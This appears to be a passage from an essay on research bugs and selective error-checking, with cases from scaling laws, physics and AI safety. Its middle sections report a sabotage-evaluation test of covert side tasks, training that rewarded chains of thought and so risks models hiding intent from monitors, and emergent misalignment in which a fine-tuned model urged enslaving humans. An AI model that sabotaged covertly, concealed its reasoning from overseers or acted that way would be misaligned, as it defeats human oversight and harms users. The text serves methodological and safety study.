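Here *L* is the final loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. The computing that a training run needs is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. If that product is fixed, the lowest loss comes from making *N* grow in proportion to computing raised to the power

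*a* = β / (α + β)

If *a* is 0.5, the model and its training text should grow at the same rate.

Hoffmann's group reported that *a* was between 0.454 and 0.455. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to repeat the calculation. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a scatter plot in Hoffmann's paper. The plot's file stored the position and colour of every dot, which gave each model's size, training computation and loss (to within about 0.01). They obtained 245 runs and excluded five outliers.

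| | Original fit | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Width of the interval for *a* | 0.001 | About 0.05 |
| Recommended tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

The reported interval was about 50 times too narrow. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 50 times narrower requires 2,500 times as many. That would have meant 600,000 training runs (240 × 2,500), but Hoffmann's group probably had fewer than 500. The recommendation of 70 tokens per parameter also suggested an error, because it contradicted the paper's other two methods and the way Hoffmann's group had trained Chinchilla.

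### One fault behind both wrong numbers

The first version of the replication showed that the numbers were wrong but did not explain why. After that version came out, one of the original paper's lead authors identified the cause.

Hoffmann's group had fitted the formula with an optimizer, a program that adjusts the five unknown numbers step by step to reduce the total error. An optimizer stops when further steps seem to make too little difference. The group had given it the average error per training run instead of the sum. The same five numbers minimize both, but the average over 400 runs is 400 times smaller. If the optimizer stops when a step reduces the error by less than 0.00001, it would continue after a step that lowers the sum by 0.002, but the same step lowers the average by only 0.000005, which would make it stop.

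The optimizer therefore stopped before reaching the best fit, which gave the wrong value of *a*. The same fault produced the narrow interval. The group measured uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing runs at random from the data until there are as many as before, allowing the same run to be drawn more than once, and then fitting the formula again. This process is repeated many times. If the data leave a lot of room for doubt, the fits will differ widely. Here the optimizer hardly moved from its starting point in any round, so the fits were nearly the same, and the interval reflected how little the optimizer had moved rather than how much uncertainty the data left.

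This was a typical silent bug. The program finished, the formula looked sensible and the error bars were small. It's easy to miss that an unusually narrow interval is surprising, because it looks like precision. The bug stayed in the paper for two years. Multiplying the error by 400 and fitting again would have exposed it, since the best fit shouldn't depend on the units.

Besiroglu and colleagues found a second fault, in the rounding. The text of the paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in the source file give 0.2849. Because β is an exponent, this small difference makes the third term of the formula about 13% too large for 100 billion tokens.

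Rounding accounts for most of the visible misfit. Using the unrounded numbers closes about 87% of the gap in log-likelihood between the published formula and the refit, and the two then look much alike on a graph. Besiroglu and colleagues tested the remaining gap and found it was still far too large to be due to chance. They trace the mistaken advice about tokens per parameter to the other fault, the early stop.

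The surprising interval helped reveal the problem, though it may not have prompted the work. Besiroglu and colleagues say they were interested in the third method because other researchers were using its parameters, for example to explain why scaling laws exist and to decide how to divide computing between training a model and running it.

The paper's main advice still holds. With the error corrected, the third method agrees with the other two, and all three support growing the model and its training text equally. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite a separate study that found roughly equal growth, and another that found the best ratio depends on the quality of the text. The error most affected people who had used the published parameters directly, because a formula with the wrong exponents gives increasingly wrong predictions for larger models.

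Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, have since reproduced the correction to the interval with a program that automatically extracts data from figures. Besiroglu's group had converted the figure from PDF to SVG before reading it, and Sun and Xiao show that this conversion commonly loses some numerical precision. Their program works from the PDF, so it is a useful check on the reconstruction, though not a fully independent one, because an error in the figure would affect both results.

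### Faults with no corrected number

Some revisions are much less informative because nobody has published a new figure. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The report's evidence included SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model had scored higher than its predecessors, which Anthropic found concerning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic later told METR privately that the SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in the report's other experiments.

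That is a sensible way to respond to a correction. The specific number becomes less alarming, but finding one error is a reason to expect more in work by the same people with the same tools. METR responded to its own mistake the same way, by searching the rest of the time horizon model for other errors.

The review also describes a check that may have introduced an error. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Its risk report gave the result as 0 out of 16. Three people had originally said it was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR objects that the follow-up may have pressured them. The five may well have misunderstood the question the first time, but unless Anthropic also went back to the other eleven,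 the check could only have caught mistaken "yes" answers. Neither problem changed METR's overall view, which agrees with Anthropic's that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions is very low but not negligible.

Another experiment became unreliable because circumstances changed. METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affects the speed of software developers, and found that models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. A follow-up with newer models suggested a speed-up, but METR warns in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the method no longer works. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain jobs out of the study, because they expected AI to make the work faster and presumably didn't want to do it without help. This left the study with the jobs where AI helped less.

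Many developers had also begun to run AI agents on several jobs at once, so the time spent on each job no longer measured how much they got done. METR believes the raw data probably understate the speed-up, but it can't say by how much and is redesigning the study. It has not withdrawn its earlier finding about early-2025 models. A search for bugs would not have found the problem, because it lay in who took part and what they chose to submit. Finding it required knowing how developers were responding to the study.

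### The cases compared

| Finding | Fault | How it came to light | Size of the correction | What survived | Did surprise prompt the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizons | Penalty that flattened the curves | METR corrected its own model | Up to 20% lower for recent models; Opus 4.6 went from 14.5 to 12 hours | Opus 4.6's lead and most of its jump over Opus 4.5 | METR's post doesn't say |
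| Chinchilla's third method | Optimizer stopped early; exponent rounded | Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data, and an original author found the cause of the early stop | Interval 50 times wider; about 20 tokens per parameter instead of 70 | Equal growth of model and training text | Partly, since the narrow interval was a major clue |
| Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena | Undisclosed problems with the method | Anthropic told METR | Probably lower, by an unpublished amount | METR's agreement that the overall risk is very low | Unknown |
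| METR's follow-up developer trial | Developers held back the jobs AI would speed up most | METR examined who took part and what they submitted | Speed-up probably larger; no new figure | The earlier slowdown | METR's report doesn't say |
| METR's 80% time horizons | None agreed; analysts dispute the method | Outside reanalysis | Anything from about a tenth of METR's figure to twice as much | Still in dispute | Not applicable |

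Published corrections like these include only errors that someone looked for, found and was willing to publish, so they can't give an error rate for AI safety research. To calculate one, somebody would have to check a representative sample of findings and count how many had errors.

Whether errors are found also depends on how open the researchers were. METR publishes its analysis code and results, and Hoffmann's group published a figure detailed enough for outsiders to recover data from hundreds of training runs. A group that released only its final numbers could make the same mistakes and no one would be able to find them. A longer record of corrections may therefore reflect more errors or just more openness.

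## What the habit misses and what it costs

Researchers who look for bugs mainly in surprising results will miss bugs that produce ordinary ones. Correcting errors unevenly in this way may also bias the research record. When a surprising finding is true, researchers may lose time checking it or wrongly dismiss it.

### Bugs behind expected results

Nobody has a reason to look for a bug that produces the expected number. Two AI companies disclosed errors of this kind in 2026, both involving the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Safety researchers read this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out those signs without changing its behavior.

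Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview describes a technical error that gave reward code access to the model's chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved office tasks, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

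Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT) at least twice, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, since OpenAI's models seemed to write down their intent to misbehave quite readily.

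OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same mistake. In part of the training of several recent models, the language models that graded answers could also see the chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts that OpenAI found this by building a program to detect such exposure and running it on past training runs. Redwood had not noticed the problem from the models' behaviour.

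OpenAI's follow-up tests were fairly reassuring. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades, and a score for how much the reasoning reveals about a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant during training. Redwood's reviewer judged that this removed about 80% of the extra concern, but gave an example of what the tests could miss. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down each time, that would affect 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives ten times this share, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) That is too few to change either measurement, but in a very large training run it is perhaps enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the wish. The model would then look better aligned, so few people would look for a bug.

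The remedy is to run some checks whatever the result. Redwood suggests having someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of all examples include a chain of thought, the reader has a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one, but must know that it shouldn't be there. This check would probably have missed Anthropic's earlier error, which exposed the reasoning in fewer than one sample in 10,000. A program can look for faults that rare by changing only the chain of thought in many attempts and testing whether the reward changes. Redwood guesses that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

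Null results can hide bugs in the same way, because most ideas fail and nobody is surprised when another one does. Suppose a researcher tests 100 ideas, 10 of which work, and bugs hide the effect in a fifth of her experiments. If her tests make no other mistakes, she gets 92 null results, of which 90, or about 98%, are correct, so no single one seems worth debugging. But she has wrongly rejected two of her ten good ideas. The self-taught programmer with the faulty attention mechanism rejected a good idea this way.

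She doesn't need to debug all 92. A positive control with a planted effect tests the code that all the experiments share. It won't catch bugs in code written for a single idea, so she should spend an extra hour on the failed experiments she had most expected to work.

### Debugging only the disappointments

Selective checking does more damage than leaving a few bugs in place. Suppose researchers make 200 comparisons between a baseline and a new method that is in fact useless. In 20 comparisons a bug adds 5 points to the new method's score, in another 20 a bug takes 5 points away, and the remaining 160 show no difference. What the full set of results says about the method depends on which ones people debug:

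| Results that people debug | False gains left | False losses left | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Only the disappointing ones | 20 | 0 | +0.5 |
| A random half of all results | about 10 | about 10 | about 0 |
| Every result that differs from zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, every correction improved the result it was applied to, but the data as a whole got worse. Even an average gain of half a point can mislead. With no other noise, its standard error is about 0.11 points, so someone who pooled the 200 results would be very confident that the method works. If people publish only the gains, readers will see 20 results of +5.

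There is some evidence that errors tend to favour what researchers expect. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, cites a 1978 review of 21 psychology studies in which observers recorded about 140,000 responses by hand. About two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, whereas unbiased errors would have done so about half the time.

Physicists have also missed errors in results that agreed with theory. Nichols and Hull, who made the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light, reported agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. When Bell and Green later rechecked the calculations, they found a wrong constant, several unit errors and logarithms in the wrong base. After these corrections, the result disagreed with the theory by 10%. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have checked their arithmetic more carefully if the mistakes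 had spoiled the agreement.

Gao's advice is better because it covers every surprising result, including the welcome ones. A researcher who expects the useless method to do nothing, and debugs every result that differs from zero, reaches the right answer, but partly because her expectation was right.

Suppose instead that the method really adds 3 points, while she still expects no effect. The same bugs now give 160 results of +3, 20 of +8 and 20 of −2. She debugs anything more than 4 points from zero, so she corrects the +8s to +3 and leaves the −2s alone. This lowers her average from 3 to 2.5, closer to the zero she expected, even though she applied the same threshold to gains and losses.

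### Measurements after Millikan

*Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's well-known story about this kind of bias and compares it with the published record. Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge with falling oil drops and got a value slightly too low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, each later measurement came out a little higher than the last. He said that experimenters looked for a mistake until they found one when their number was far above Millikan's, but didn't look so hard when it was close to his.

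Feynman gave no reference. The values below are a selection from the 2021 compilation, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.6022.

| Year | Experimenter | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | 1.6028 ± 0.0008 |
| 1935 | Bearden | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |

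The published values show little of the gradual creep Feynman described. By 1931 the published value was already slightly above the modern one, and the change came with a new method based on X-rays. Only two of the experiments that didn't use oil drops have results that look biased toward Millikan's low number, and the error bar of one includes the modern value. The compilation covers only the papers its author could obtain, and readers can't tell from a published value how many times someone recalculated it first. Feynman may well have been right about the psychology, but his example is weak evidence for it.

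Jeng gives a better example. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, its g-factor. They expected 1 and got 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. Around the same time, the American physicist Barnett had measured 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4, which were further from the correct value than his first results.

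Errors like these don't usually last, because other people measure the same quantity in other ways. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) stresses this check, which the philosopher Charles Peirce discussed in 1878. The X-ray value for the electron's charge, for example, didn't depend on the viscosity of air. Replication protects machine learning less when groups share libraries and benchmarks. The averaging error in gradient accumulation was in many training programs, so two groups could easily have confirmed each other's mistake.

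### Hiding the answer until the debugging is done

Blind analysis removes the temptation by hiding the result from the people looking for errors. The social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for its wider use in a *Nature* essay, which Stanford News (2015) summarises. In a passage that Christensen quotes, they say researchers should finish debugging and make all their analytical decisions before they learn the result.

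A search for free quarks shows how much it can matter to hide the result during analysis. William Fairbank's group measured the charge on small niobium spheres and got −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 times the electron's charge, very close to the thirds that quark theory predicts. Other experimenters found no free quarks. Fairbank's group then added a secret random number to the raw data, redid all the calculations and removed it only at the end. The charges came out at +0.189 and +0.253, which fit no major theory.

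For a comparison of two language models, a simple version would go like this:

1. A program puts the new model's outputs in one folder and the baseline's in another, labels them X and Y by a coin toss, and stores the key where the researcher won't look.
2. She reads outputs from both folders, fixes the scoring code and decides which questions to exclude, applying every change to both.
3. She freezes the code, opens the key and reports the result.

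Blinding won't make her better at finding bugs. If she finds half of them, the other half stay in the data. But she has no reason to check gains harder than losses, so in the example with 200 comparisons, about 10 false gains and 10 false losses would remain, and the average would still be close to zero.

Blind analysis suits evaluation better than training. A researcher can't debug a new training procedure without knowing which procedure it is and watching its loss. Even in evaluation, the outputs may reveal which model produced them, for instance if only one model puts its answers in boxes. A secret offset like the one Fairbank's group used would also hide useful warnings, such as a score far below chance, so the researcher would have to check for impossible values before adding it.

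Exploratory work is even harder to blind. mathbabe's *Debiasing techniques in science* (2015) doubts that blinding fits ordinary data science, where analysts look at the data first and form a story from what they see. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, on experiments in psychology, points out that someone other than the analyst has to do the blinding. A program can do it instead, but a researcher working alone can always open the key early. Not all physicists accept the need for blinding, and Golub's *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues against the standard case for it in nuclear and particle physics.

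The researcher also needs a rule for what to do if the result astonishes her when she opens the key. She will want to start debugging again, and she may be right to. The honest course is to report the blind result, then any later correction and the reason for it.

### A surprise that survived

People who stop investigating a result because it is probably a bug are the most likely to miss a true discovery. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones, is a surprising safety finding that could have been missed this way.

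Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI came across it while studying how much models know about themselves. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. When asked for ratings out of 100, the model gave the security of its code 15 and its own alignment 40. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how the group decided to investigate because of the low alignment score. In their first test, the model refused to give a recipe for napalm, which suggested that nothing was wrong. But when they asked harmless questions, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested antifreeze muffins to someone who had had enough of her husband.

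A bug would have been a sensible first guess, since OpenAI's reversed reward sign had shown that a coding error can cause this sort of behaviour. The group trained several comparison models, which The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes:

| Comparison model | Explanation it tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Same requests, answered with secure code | Any extra training on code does this | No misalignment |
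| Same insecure code, but users ask for it for teaching | The flawed code alone does this | No misalignment |
| Model trained to accept harmful requests | The model has merely lost its refusals | Accepted many more harmful requests, but gave fewer malicious answers to innocent questions |
| 500 different examples instead of 6,000 | A few odd examples are enough | Little misalignment |

These comparisons also help to rule out bugs, because a fault in the questions or the scoring would probably have affected the model trained on secure code too.

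Before publishing, the group asked AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various results, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. Such a survey makes it harder for anyone to claim afterwards to have expected them. Evans admitted when announcing the finding that "we cannot fully explain it".

Other groups soon found the effect with different data. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and got malicious answers up to 40% of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the original result in GPT-4o.

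The later work also narrowed the claim. The best-known figure, that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, comes from eight questions that Betley's group had chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds each. Only two models showed the effect with both seeds, and three more showed it with one. It usually appeared late, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code, so in five of the seven affected runs they could avoid it by stopping early and still keep at least 90% of the skill. They call the effect an artefact of overtraining, which seems a little strong because the models saw each example only once.

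It is less clear whether the training data must be malicious. *Position* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 5.9% after training on harmless aesthetic preferences, about as high as other groups have measured for insecure code. That rate excludes incoherent answers, which made up nearly a quarter of the model's 1,200, so the training may have partly damaged the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single rate can count lost ability as misalignment, and that it also depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions. The effect varies by question, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict the scores from the model's internal activity before the training.

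In a follow-up, *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid cure disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Training on risky advice still caused the original misalignment.

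Researchers can distrust a result without losing a discovery. The checks that Betley's group ran became the main evidence in their paper, and dropping the result unchecked would have been a great loss. Suppose a strange result has a 20% chance of being true, a proper check takes 40 hours, and a true finding would be worth 1,000 hours to other people. The check is then worth 200 hours on average, five times the time it takes. Anthropic has since used datasets from papers on emergent misalignment to test the system that monitors its training, and the system reliably detected all of them.

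### Speed against care

Checking everything would be safe but very slow. Gao warns that a long, complex project will almost certainly have a bug that invalidates weeks or months of work. He says careful testing helps but slows research a lot, and he doesn't know the right balance.

A rough calculation shows why it is hard to find. Suppose a project needs 50 experiments, each building on the last.

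- A fast researcher takes one day per experiment, with a 2% chance each time of introducing a bug that spoils that experiment and all later ones.
- A careful researcher takes a quarter longer, and her chance is 0.5%.

If both researchers find such bugs only at the end and then repeat the spoiled work without new mistakes, the fast one loses about 19 days on average, for a total of 69, and the careful one loses about 7, for a total of 70. If care added only 10% to each experiment, the careful researcher would finish in about 61 days, roughly 8 days before the fast one.

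Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends heavily on how much work it takes, and also on the stage of the project. An automatic test that runs in a minute is nearly always worth having, but having a second person reimplement every experiment is not. Neel Nanda thinks believing something false for a while during early exploration does little harm, provided the researcher moves fast and keeps trying to disprove it. He also warns that too much scepticism at that stage can stop people from following up promising ideas.

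### Sharing a result before checking it

A researcher should tell close colleagues about a surprising result almost immediately if they might recognise the bug or are about to make a decision that the result would change. A wider audience can usually wait until she has run the quick checks and at least one good control, because people outside the project will repeat the number without its caveats, and a correction rarely reaches all of them. If waiting could hurt someone, as when a model already in use seems to give dangerous medical advice, she should warn the model's developer privately while she continues checking.

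The label should let a reader judge the result without asking her anything. For a result like emergent misalignment, an early note might read:

> **This result is unchecked.** The model from one training run gave harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model, across 8 questions with 50 answers each. I have read 40 of the answers, and the scoring looks right. I chose the questions after seeing some answers, and I don't have a control model yet. I'd put the chance of a bug or artefact at 50%, so I'm asking people not to cite this or build on it before Friday's update.

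The note gives the size of the test, the checks done and not done, and a probability that later evidence can show to be too high or too low, because the word "preliminary" alone would give the reader almost no information.

Sharing a draft with critics is a useful step between a private note and publication. OpenAI showed Redwood an early version of its post about exposed chains of thought. Redwood's reviewer couldn't evaluate some key claims, and OpenAI added the missing information before publishing.

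Unchecked results and unexplained results need separate labels. Betley's group published a result that they had tested against several alternatives but still couldn't explain. Other researchers could then start work on the explanation straight away. Waiting until the group understood the result would have delayed the replications and most of the corrections.
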